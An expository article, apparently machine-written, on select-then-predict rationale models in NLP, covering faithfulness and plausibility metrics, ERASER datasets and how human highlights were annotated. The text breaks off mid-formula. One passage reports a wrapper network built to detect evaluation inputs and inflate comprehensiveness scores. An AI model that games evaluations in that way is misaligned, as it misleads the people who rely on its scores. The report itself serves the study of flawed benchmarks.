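# Training rationale selectors on human-highlighted evidence

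## Select-then-predict models and the two tests of a rationale

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing. It may label a film review positive or negative, or decide whether an encyclopedia article supports a claim. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and their internal arithmetic gives a user almost no idea why a text received its label. A select-then-predict model addresses this problem with two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of its words or sentences, and a predictor outputs the label from the picked part alone. Someone who doubts the label can read that part, which is usually much shorter than the text.

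A person who labels a review as negative can also mark the words that justify the label, and researchers have collected such marks for several kinds of text. A selector can learn from labels alone, in which case it picks whatever words help the predictor, or it can also learn to reproduce the human marks. Training on the marks aims to produce selections that people find sensible. Selections that seem sensible may not show what the model relied on, though, and the scores researchers use to tell these two qualities apart have defects.

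The literature uses "rationale" for both what a person marked and what a model picked. Calling the first a "highlight" and the second a "selection" is clearer.

### The selector, the predictor and the mask

The neural version of the design goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016). An invented review of ten words, with the label "positive", is enough to show how it works:

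> The film starts slowly but superb acting rescues the ending

For each word the selector computes a probability of selection. A random draw from those probabilities gives the mask z, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per word. If the selector picks "but superb acting", the mask is z = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The prediction is then

ŷ = pred(z ⊙ x), with z drawn from sel(x)

Here x is the text as a sequence of word vectors, and ⊙ multiplies each vector by its mask entry, so an unselected word's vector becomes zero and cannot affect ŷ. This yes-or-no mask is called a hard mask. The main alternative, soft attention weights, scales each word's influence without removing any word entirely.

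Lei and colleagues gave their selector no highlights. They trained both networks together, on labels only, to minimise the average over masks of

L(ŷ, y) + λ₁·|z| + λ₂·Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the label loss, which grows as the prediction departs from the true label y. The second is the length penalty, which adds λ₁ for each of the |z| selected words. Without it the selector could select the entire text and explain nothing. The last term adds λ₂ for each switch between selected and unselected words. The two penalties total 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ for "But superb acting" and 3λ₁ + 6λ₂ for three scattered words such as "film", "slowly" and "superb", so the last term favours phrases. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) changed the length term to λ₁·max(0, |z|/n − d), where n is the length of the text and d a target share. A selector with a target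 of 20 per cent is then penalised only for the excess, which in the example is one word in ten.

A discrete mask is hard to train with gradient descent because a small change in the selector's parameters either leaves a word's entry unchanged or flips it, and neither gives a usable gradient. Averaging over every possible mask would avoid this problem, but even ten words allow 1,024 masks, so training usually relies on a few random samples. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) reports that training this way is unstable.

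Papers use different names for the two parts, and "encoder" can mean either one. Lei and colleagues call the selector the generator and the predictor the encoder, while *ERASER* by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) uses "encoder" for the selector. *ERASER* is a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights that later work uses as a common standard for comparison.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and the word "horror"

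A selection can be judged by its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized many papers for conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge would mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

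Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. On this view, agreement with human highlights measures only plausibility. They exclude the correct labels too, because a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation.

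*Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) draws a related but more concrete distinction between evidence and explanations. Evidence is information that lets a user quickly check whether a label is right. It depends on the task rather than the model, so one can compare the evidence a machine extracts with what people marked. An explanation gives the reasons behind one particular model's prediction, so no human-made answer key exists for it.

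Their example is the sentence "A horror movie that lacks cohesion". In a large collection of IMDb film reviews, the word "horror" predicts a negative review because horror films tend to get lower ratings than other genres. No expert would mark "horror" as evidence that this review is negative; they would mark "lacks cohesion". But if a classifier relies on "horror", then that word is the correct explanation of its output, and "lacks cohesion" is a false explanation despite being good evidence.

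The training objective of Lei and colleagues has no term that separates evidence from words that merely help predict the label. Selecting "horror" lowers the label loss and, because it is one word, adds very little to the length penalty. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that labels alone leave the task of finding evidence underspecified, and that a model needs at least some human highlights to learn it. This is the basic argument for training selectors on highlights, but it concerns evidence and does not show that the resulting rationales will be faithful.

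### Scoring agreement with people

Suppose an annotator highlights "superb acting rescues the ending" in the invented review, five words, while the selector picks "but superb acting", three words. They share two. The token scores follow directly:

- Precision = shared words / selected words = 2/3 = 0.67
- Recall = shared words / highlighted words = 2/5 = 0.40
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.50

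All three run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Software such as ferret, a Python library for evaluating explanations, sets F1 to zero when either precision or recall is zero. Ferret's token scores follow the ERASER code. Recall is somewhat unreliable because annotators often stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. Full recall therefore shows only that the selector found what the annotator marked, and a selector that finds further good evidence loses precision.

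Intersection-over-union F1 works on whole spans (unbroken stretches of text) and gives credit for near misses. For one selected span and one highlighted span,

IOU = words in both / words in either = 2/6 = 0.33

A selected span counts as a match if its IOU with some highlighted span passes a threshold. Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of selected spans, recall is the same number divided by the number of highlighted spans, and F1 combines them as before. DeYoung and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, so the example has no match and scores 0. Paranjape and colleagues set it at 0.1, so the same selection matches and scores a perfect 1.

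That gap makes it unsafe to compare IOU F1 across papers. For a single pair of spans, an IOU of 0.5 is equivalent to a token F1 of 0.67, and an IOU of 0.1 to a token F1 of 0.18. Paranjape and colleagues report ERASER's published scores for a supervised selector and predictor next to their own rerun of the same system. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, token F1 rises from 13.4 per cent in the published scores to 18.4 in the rerun, while IOU F1 rises from 5.2 to 31.5. On film reviews, token F1 rises from 14.5 to 16.2 and IOU F1 from 7.5 to 15.7. Some of the increase in IOU F1 may come from the rerun itself, which did not reproduce the published results, but the looser threshold probably accounts for most of it.

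The scores so far require a definite selection. When a model gives each word a continuous score instead, researchers use the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. They rank the words by score, move a threshold down the list, and record precision and recall at each step. One standard way to compute the area, given in the documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, is

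AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁)·Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall after the first n words. Suppose the selector scored the review as follows, so that its three highest words are the selection above.

| Rank | Word | Score | Highlighted | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | but | 0.70 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 3 | acting | 0.60 | yes | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | rescues | 0.55 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
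| 5 | slowly | 0.50 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 6 | ending | 0.30 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 7 | film | 0.20 | no | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 8 | starts | 0.10 | no | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| 9 | The (first word) | 0.05 | no | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| 10 | the (ninth word) | 0.02 | yes | 5/10 = 0.50 |

Recall rises by one fifth at each highlighted word and does not change elsewhere, so AP = 0.2 × (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.50) = 0.72. A higher AP is better. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives a different area, 0.68 here. According to scikit-learn, this method can be too optimistic in general.

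An AUPRC means little without the AUPRC of random scores, which depends on how much of the text people marked. In ERASER, random scores get an AUPRC of 0.014 on long medical articles and 0.594 on short commonsense questions. Two established methods for scoring words do slightly worse than chance on the commonsense questions, where a gradient-based method gets 0.585 and LIME gets 0.544.

### Scoring faithfulness

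The scores for faithfulness leave the human highlight out and look at what the classifier does when words disappear. DeYoung and colleagues define two. Write p(text) for the probability that the classifier gives, on some version of the text, to the label it predicted from the full text:

- Comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the selection)
- Sufficiency = p(full text) − p(selection alone)

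Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.80 on the selected words "but superb acting", and 0.55 on the remainder, "The film starts slowly rescues the ending". Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. Higher is better, because a large drop suggests that the prediction depended on the removed words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Lower is better, because a small drop means the selected words alone nearly preserve the prediction.

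Other papers define sufficiency so that higher is better, so readers need to check the formula before interpreting a score. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) subtracts in the opposite order, which gives −0.10 for the same selection. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) uses 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(selection alone)), which gives 0.90. Both conventions were still in use in 2026. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech, counts low sufficiency as good, while *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, follows Carton and colleagues and counts high sufficiency as good.

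Both scores also depend on the length of the rationale. Selecting the entire review gives an ideal sufficiency of zero and a comprehensiveness as large as deleting every word can make it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the length by taking the top k words from a ranking, where k is the average length of human highlights in the dataset. This makes the scores depend slightly on human annotation, although they were meant not to. Alternatively, they average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

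The scores are awkward to apply to a strict select-then-predict model because they start from a prediction on the full text, which the predictor never receives. DeYoung and colleagues do not report them for such models. They regard hard selection as faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the selected text. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" designs should have to pass the same tests as any other explanation.

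The two scores can also rank rationales differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, using a model with four input features. On a scale from 0 to 1, selecting the second and third features gives a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75. Selecting the third and fourth gives 0.70 and 0.95. For the same prediction by the same model, the first selection is better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and the second is better on comprehensiveness, so neither is more faithful by both measures.

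Redundant evidence is a common reason for a low comprehensiveness score. Carton and colleagues show a Wikipedia comment with more than one insult, in which the annotator marked only part of the abuse. The marked words alone fully preserved the prediction, but deleting them left another insult in place, so comprehensiveness was only 0.001.

### Texts that no one would write

Deleting "superb acting" from a review can leave "The film starts slowly rescues the ending". No reviewer would write that, and a classifier trained on whole reviews had nothing like it in its training data. If the classifier's confidence drops, the cause may be the missing phrase or the oddness of the remaining text.

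*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with an extreme case. A classifier is trained on the sentiment of single words, and each word's importance is then tested by replacing it with a placeholder. Every test compares the prediction for the real word with the prediction for the placeholder, which never occurred in training. The classifier's output for the placeholder depends largely on its starting weights and training settings, and so the importance score does too. Changing the random seed can change which words look important, even when the data stays the same.

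As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add a copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random and its label unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the classifiers became much more robust to missing words. They do not claim that this entirely removes the influence of the seed, and because it must be done during training, it cannot help with a classifier already in use.

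Carton and colleagues studied the same mismatch by measuring accuracy. They trained one version of the language model RoBERTa on full texts and another on human highlights, then tested both on highlights alone. The version trained on highlights was more accurate on four of six datasets. So when highlights seem to contain too little evidence, the model's unfamiliarity with their format is at least part of the reason.

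Hsia and colleagues showed how far someone could exploit the problem by wrapping an ordinary classifier in a second network that detects whether an input is a whole text, a selection or a remainder. The wrapper passes whole texts to the original classifier, reports full confidence in the label for a selection, and reports none for a remainder. On film reviews, with attention weights choosing the words, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the task F1 of 92.4 or the explanations of ordinary reviews. Even randomly chosen words reached 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME, the best method in the comparison without it, scored 0.38. Developers who train a model in the ordinary way are not deliberately cheating, but the result makes it hard to treat a higher score as proof of a better explanation, especially when a developer has optimised for the score.

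### What the classifier outputs for an empty text

Carton and colleagues found the other weakness in data on personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Annotators marked the attacks, so a harmless comment has little or nothing marked. Their classifier had learned to output "no attack" by default, even for an empty input. The empty highlight for one harmless comment therefore scored 0.971 on sufficiency, where 1 is perfect, and 0 on comprehensiveness. Both scores result from the classifier's default, so they don't measure the quality of the highlight.

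Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much confidence the classifier loses when it loses everything, a quantity they call the null difference:

NullDiff = max(0, p(full text) − p(empty text))

Using their own version of sufficiency, in which higher is better, and treating negative drops in confidence as zero, they rescale both scores:

- NormSuff = (Suff(selection) − Suff(empty)) / (1 − Suff(empty))
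- NormComp = Comp(selection) / NullDiff

Suff(empty) is the sufficiency of selecting nothing, which equals 1 − NullDiff. Both results are clipped between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

Suppose the classifier in the invented example gives "positive" a probability of 0.40 on an empty text. The null difference is then 0.50, and Suff(empty) is also 0.50. Normalised sufficiency is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. Now suppose a second classifier gives the same outputs on the review, the selection and the remainder, but 0.80 on an empty text. Its null difference is 0.10. Raw sufficiency is still 0.90, but normalised sufficiency is (0.90 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0, because the classifier gives "positive" the same probability on "but superb acting" as on an empty text. Normalised comprehensiveness is 3.5, clipped to 1, so a small null difference can also make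 a score look perfect. If the null difference is zero, both formulas are undefined.

On the Wikipedia comments, normalisation lowered the sufficiency of the "no attack" highlights to just above that of an empty text. However, normalised scores still depend on the model. Carton and colleagues tracked RoBERTa during training and found that accuracy settled after one pass over the data, while the normalised scores for the same human highlights kept changing, considerably so in some datasets. Two equally accurate versions of the same classifier can therefore produce different faithfulness scores for the same highlights.

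## What human highlights record

When a selector trains on human highlights, it learns to pick what annotators marked, so what it learns depends on what they were trying to mark. Take the annotator who highlighted "superb acting rescues the ending" in the invented review. That highlight could mean at least four things:

- The five words are enough evidence for the label "positive", though other words might support it too.
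- They are all the evidence, and nothing else in the review supports the label.
- They are the annotator's own reason, the words that led this person to judge the review positive.
- They are a justification that the annotator found after learning that the correct label was "positive".

If annotators marked only enough evidence to support the label, the training loss penalises a selector for picking further good evidence. If they were justifying a label they already knew, their highlights do not show how people decide. The annotation instructions are the best guide to what the highlights mean, and they differ considerably between datasets.

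### The seven ERASER datasets

DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER mostly from highlights that other researchers had collected for their own purposes. In Evidence Inference, the task is to decide whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change some outcome. In FEVER, it is to decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. MultiRC has questions about short paragraphs, with candidate answers to judge true or false. CoS-E has multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Each e-SNLI example is a pair of sentences, labeled by whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

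| Dataset | Training examples | Tokens per text | Unit marked (average tokens) | Exhaustive, according to ERASER | Cohen's kappa (texts compared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 7,958 | 4,761 | sentences (39) | part of the test set | none reported |
| BoolQ | 6,363 | 3,583 | one passage (110) | part of the test set | 0.62 (199) |
| Movie Reviews | 1,600 | 774 | phrases (8) | test set | 0.71 (96) |
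| FEVER | 97,957 | 327 | sentences (31) | yes | 0.85 (24) |
| MultiRC | 24,029 | 303 | sentences (22) | yes | 0.73 (99) |
| CoS-E | 8,733 | 28 | words (7) | yes | 0.62 (100) |
| e-SNLI | 549,309 | 16 | words (2) | yes | 0.74 (9,807) |

The "yes" entries need some caution. DeYoung and colleagues describe these highlights only as "more or less" exhaustive by default, and the original instructions do not always support that description.

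### What the annotators had to do

The film reviews have the oldest highlights in the collection. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) started with 2,000 reviews that were already labeled. Its guidelines asked annotators to mark the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film or avoid it. They were to mark enough to support the label convincingly and then stop: "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." They could skim a plot summary even if that meant missing something. One of the three authors then highlighted 1,800 reviews alone, marking an average of 8.55 phrases per review, so a selector trained on these reviews learns one person's habits.

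For e-SNLI, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers both sentences and the correct label. The workers marked the words they considered essential to the label and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. Each label had its own rule:

- For entailment, workers had to mark at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in the premise and at least one in the hypothesis.
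- For neutral pairs, they could mark words in the hypothesis only.

Camburu and colleagues wanted the neutral rule to stress that the relation runs in one direction and to stop workers from confusing the two sentences. The rules also helped them filter out bad answers.

In one neutral pair, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing while a woman stands behind her, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing". The annotator explained, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." This explanation compares two words in the premise with two in the hypothesis, but the rule allowed the annotator to highlight only "daughter" and "mother". If the hypothesis were instead "The swing is empty", which contradicts the premise, the annotator would have to highlight words in both sentences, and "child" and "empty" would be the obvious choice.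 Both judgments depend on "child", but the annotator could highlight it only for the contradiction. A predictor that received only "daughter" and "mother" would have nothing to compare them with, though it could learn that a highlight with no premise words means "neutral", which is a form of label leakage.

The highlights in MultiRC come from the people who wrote its questions. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, asked crowd workers for questions that no single sentence of a paragraph could answer. For each question, the writer also gave a correct answer and listed the sentences needed to reach it. The researchers dropped questions that needed fewer than two sentences or more than four. They then showed workers each question with just one of its listed sentences, and dropped the question if a majority judged any one sentence to be enough. The remaining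 5,825 questions have an average of 2.37 listed sentences. The paper describes no test of whether the listed sentences were enough without the rest of the paragraph.

Workers wrote the answer options only after the supporting sentences had been listed. For a question about what human children learn by playing games and sports, the correct answer, "They learn to follow rules and work together", combines two sentences near the end of the paragraph. One false option, "hunting skills", comes from an earlier sentence about big cats. ERASER turns each option into a separate true-or-false example and gives all of them the question's highlight. The listed sentences are therefore evidence for answering the question, and nobody chose them to show that "hunting skills" is wrong.

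The CoS-E procedure was simpler. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, gave workers a question, its answer options and the correct answer, and asked them to highlight the words in the question that justified it. Each question had only one annotator, who could not continue without highlighting something, even when the justification lay outside the text. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the answer is "have fun". A worker can mark "friends", but the question doesn't state that friends usually meet to enjoy themselves.

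*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a widely used dataset outside ERASER, uses another procedure. Three workers labeled each of about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose "hateful" or "offensive", two or three workers highlighted words that could justify that label, marking about 5.5 tokens in posts that average 23. Normal posts have no highlights.

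### Enough evidence or all of it

The guidelines for the film reviews and for FEVER both ask for enough evidence. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) told annotators to consider whether the selected sentences alone would give them strong reason to believe the claim was true or false. They also advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

To find out how much this left unmarked, Thorne and colleagues had experts re-annotate 1 per cent of the data. The experts had no suggested time limit and were told to search all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence. Measured against the experts' sentences, the ordinary annotators had 95 per cent precision but only 72 per cent recall. Many of the misses came from claims such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which an expert added 34 sentences, most of them listing his films. Thorne and colleagues concluded that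 complete evidence was not feasible. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a competition on the same data, attributes the gaps to a trade-off between speed and recall. The organisers had annotators check any new evidence that the competing systems retrieved and used it to extend the test set.

ERASER still lists FEVER as exhaustive, while Carton and colleagues list it as non-exhaustive. The experts' results support Carton and colleagues, though recall may be higher in ERASER's version of FEVER, which leaves out claims that need more than one document.

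It is also doubtful that e-SNLI's highlights are exhaustive, though both papers treat them that way. Camburu and colleagues required a complete justification only for entailment. For neutral and contradictory pairs, they encouraged workers to mention everything relevant but accepted an explanation that mentioned one thing. Even the stricter rule did not work very well. In a manual check of 1,000 written explanations, the error rate was 20 per cent for entailment, against 7 per cent for neutral pairs and 9 per cent for contradictions, partly because workers often gave only one of the required arguments. These rates apply to the explanations, not the highlights, but the same workers had just chosen the highlighted words to use in their explanations.

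The clearest measure of the gap comes from ERASER, for which DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in some texts from the datasets with partial highlights. In the validation data for film reviews, the exhaustive highlights cover 19.1 per cent of the text and the original ones 7.5 per cent. For the medical articles, the figures are 4.5 and 1.4 per cent. Medical professionals marked the exhaustive highlights in those articles, taking 31 minutes per article. The original and exhaustive highlights came from different people, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

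The gap also shows how much precision a selector can lose by finding good evidence outside the original highlights. Suppose a selector picks exactly the exhaustive highlight in a film review, and the original highlight lies entirely inside it. Measured against the original highlight, the selector has perfect recall, but its precision is 7.5/19.1 = 0.39 and its token F1 is 0.56. A training loss built on the original highlights would count about three fifths of the selection as mistakes.

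Highlights do not always contain enough evidence. Zaidan and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on full reviews, on reviews without their highlights, and on highlights alone, and always tested it on full reviews. Accuracy was highest with full reviews, lower without the highlights, and lowest with highlights alone. The text that annotators had not highlighted was therefore useful to the classifier, although the classifier trained on highlights alone also had far fewer words to learn from.

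Rajani and colleagues found a similar gap on CoS-E, where a classifier answered 53.0 per cent of questions correctly when given the highlighted words and 63.8 per cent when given the full question. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 FEVER examples themselves, most of the wrongly annotated ones had the right label but insufficient evidence.

### Reasons and justifications

A highlight can record an annotator's own reason for a label only if the same person chose the label and marked what led to it. Annotators for Movie Reviews, e-SNLI and CoS-E were instead given the correct label before they highlighted anything. The question writers for MultiRC also knew the answer when they listed the supporting sentences. Rajani and colleagues noticed that some CoS-E workers justified the correct answer by eliminating the others, which is easy to do when one already knows the correct answer.

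HateXplain looks closer to a record of people's reasons, but Mathew and colleagues could not always get the original labeller to highlight the post. Workers also had to justify the majority's label, so someone who had voted "normal" might have to mark words that showed the post was offensive. FEVER comes closest, since the same annotator judged the claim and selected the sentences in a single task. But annotators were told to select sentences that would convince a reader with no other information, which may differ from those that first convinced the annotator.

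A small study by Zaidan and colleagues shows how much an annotator's choice of label can influence what they mark. Four annotators read 50 reviews, chose a label for each and marked support for it. In four cases, a passage that one annotator marked as support for a positive label overlapped with one that another marked as support for a negative label. One such passage begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". It contains both criticism and praise, and what a reader marks depends on the conclusion they want to support.

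A justification written afterwards is adequate for a user who wants to check a label. It is evidence in Pruthi and colleagues' sense, regardless of how the annotator arrived at the label. It is a weaker basis for the claim that highlights teach a model how people decide. Zaidan and colleagues wrote that their classifier could learn from an annotator's "decision-making strategy", but their annotator had not chosen the labels. Mathew and colleagues suggested that training on highlights could make a model's decisions more like human ones. Their procedure supports this only for the posts where the highlighter had also chosen the final label.

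### How far annotators agree

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators after allowing for chance. If pₒ is the share of words on which they agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose one annotator marks "superb acting rescues the ending" in the invented review and another marks "superb acting rescues". They agree on eight of the ten words, so pₒ = 0.80. The first marked 50 per cent of the words and the second 30 per cent, so pₑ = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50, and κ = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

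Agreement between annotators in ERASER ranges from about 0.62 on BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 on FEVER. DeYoung and colleagues call this substantial agreement or better, but the highest figure is based on just 24 texts, and only the e-SNLI figure is based on more than 199. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, the second annotators came from the research team and knew the purpose of the highlights better than most people would.

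For the other three datasets, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote. The annotator's own vote counts towards that majority, so the comparison probably overstates agreement. The film reviews had only two annotators, whose recall against the majority was 0.989 and whose precision was 0.693. This pattern would follow if a word needed both votes to count, because each annotator would then have marked every majority word. The kappas for film reviews and BoolQ measure agreement between the people who marked all the evidence in test texts, so we can infer little from them about the highlights that a selector trains on. In the film reviews, e-SNLI and CoS-E, those training highlights come from one person per example.

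Annotators seem to agree on the most conspicuous evidence and disagree mainly about how much more to mark. In the study by Zaidan and colleagues, the least thorough of the four annotators averaged 5 phrases per review and the most thorough averaged 11. The most thorough annotator marked at least part of 80 per cent of the least thorough annotator's phrases, but only 40 per cent of the most thorough annotator's phrases overlapped with the least thorough annotator's.

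Agreement is lower on hate speech. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure that can handle more than two annotators. On HateXplain, alpha is 0.49 for highlights and 0.42 for labels. On HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians annotated by two experts, it is 0.62 for highlights and 0.75 for labels. Agreement on labels therefore doesn't reliably predict agreement on highlights.

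The usual way to combine highlights from several annotators is a majority vote on each word, which can erase one annotator's evidence. If one annotator marks "superb acting", a second marks "superb" and a third marks "rescues the ending", the vote keeps only "superb". *Disagreeing Rationales* argues that on a subjective task such as hate speech, people can reasonably differ about both the label and the words that support it. If so, the third annotator has not made a mistake, and the combined highlight misrepresents what the group thought. The alternatives are to keep every word that anyone marked or to weight words by how many people marked them.

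### Changing the instructions

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested how much highlights depend on the annotation procedure. They showed crowd workers the correct label for each of 100 questions from CoS-E and 100 short film review excerpts from SST-2, and had three workers highlight each text.

The quality of the highlights depended heavily on which workers were admitted. Chiang and Lee used Amazon Mechanical Turk, which gives each worker an approval rate, the share of past work that clients accepted. When they admitted anyone with a rate above 80 per cent, about 17 per cent of the CoS-E responses had no highlight, although the instructions warned that these would be rejected. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the figure fell to 1.7 per cent. At every threshold, some workers still marked only the first word or picked words apparently at random,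 and requiring the platform's "Master" qualification did not solve the problem.

They then selected reliable workers by hand and gave them seven versions of the instructions. Four were vague requests for words or parts of the text that "support" the label or are "critical for predicting" it. Two added sample highlights of either single words or longer phrases. The last gave a precise test, in which workers marked a word if removing it would make them less confident in the label.

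On the film excerpts, workers given the precise test marked 21 per cent of the words on average, while those shown the sample phrases marked 45 per cent. The texts and labels were identical, so the instructions alone seem to have more than doubled the share of words highlighted. Workers also agreed with each other most under the precise test, and the sample phrases did not improve agreement. Most of these findings on agreement did not hold for CoS-E, where workers agreed more under all the instructions.

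The instructions also affected which explanation method looked best. Chiang and Lee used kappa to measure agreement between the highlights and word scores from several methods, taking the best match among the three workers for each text. Integrated Gradients, which scores words by how the model's output responds to them, came first at 0.47 against highlights from the precise test. Against highlights from workers who had seen sample phrases, it scored 0.34, behind a simpler gradient method at 0.41. The exact values are uncertain with 100 texts per dataset, but a benchmark that uses only one set of instructions cannot show such a reversal.

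Chiang and Lee also examined what had been disclosed about the ERASER annotations. For the exhaustive highlights in Movie Reviews, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, they found details of the workers and their pay but no detailed instructions, so readers cannot check the exact wording to work out what those highlights mean. For the other four datasets, they found instructions but no worker qualifications or pay. This slightly understates what was disclosed for FEVER, because Thorne and colleagues describe a trained team of native speakers of US English.

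### Human highlights in the tests meant for machines

Carton and colleagues tested whether human highlights would pass the faithfulness tests that researchers apply to machine selections. They used Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER, e-SNLI, SST and WikiAttack, the collection of Wikipedia comments in which annotators marked personal attacks. SST had no highlights, so they derived some from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases. On each dataset they trained four types of classifier on full texts: logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older kind of neural network) and RoBERTa. They then measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the human highlights. Higher values are better for both.

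The highlights often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, usually the most accurate of the four classifiers, comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the same highlights had lower, and therefore worse, sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or random forests. The expected differences between datasets did not appear either. Movie Reviews had the second-highest comprehensiveness of the six, although its annotators were allowed to leave evidence out.

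Some individual failures do come from the highlight. One FEVER claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator selected a sentence beginning "It was released on July 1, 1997" but left out the sentence that names the album, and sufficiency was 0.005. The annotator may have relied on the page's title to identify the album. Thorne and colleagues allowed annotators to use the title to work out what a word like "it" referred to, but did not record when they did so. The classifier received only the selected sentence, without the title that made it sufficient evidence for a person. The highlight was also incomplete in the Wikipedia comment with a second, unmarked insult.

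In other cases the classifier is at fault. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", the words that contradict each other, yet sufficiency was 0.002. Carton and colleagues conclude that the classifier had not learned this contradiction. The empty highlight for "no attack" shows the opposite error, with a near-perfect sufficiency score.

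A model can also become less confident but more accurate when it sees only the highlights. On MultiRC, RoBERTa's sufficiency score for the highlights was only 0.85, but the model answered more questions correctly from the highlights than from the full paragraphs, presumably because the highlights left out distracting sentences. On e-SNLI, where sufficiency was 0.77, accuracy fell sharply.

Carton and colleagues also deleted random words from the highlights to see how quickly the scores changed. Sufficiency fell slowly in Movie Reviews, WikiAttack and SST, because the highlights tend to contain several phrases that each support the label. It fell quickly in MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI, where the evidence often consists of parts that support the label only in combination, such as "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other. A selector that recovers half of a highlight may therefore have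 enough evidence to judge a film review, but it will often have too little to judge a contradiction.

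## How closely selectors trained without highlights agree with people

The baseline for highlight supervision is how closely a selector trained only on labels agrees with people. Collecting highlights to improve agreement is worthwhile only if training on them beats that baseline. In 2020 the baseline was low. On two datasets, a leading unsupervised selector agreed with people less than it would have by marking the entire text. By 2025 agreement was much higher on beer reviews, but there was little sign of progress on the ERASER datasets.

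### Three ways to choose text without highlights

The oldest design, the jointly trained mask of Lei and colleagues, controls length only indirectly, through a penalty. The mask keeps the whole text if the penalty's weight is too small and nothing if it is too large. Jain and colleagues saw both outcomes and had to search extensively for settings that worked. For a fair comparison, they also had to force each selection to a fixed length before giving it to the predictor.

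Paranjape and colleagues replaced the length penalty with a preset selection rate, π. Their selector gives each sentence a probability of selection, and training minimises

L = E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β·Σⱼ KL(p(mⱼ | x) ‖ r(mⱼ))

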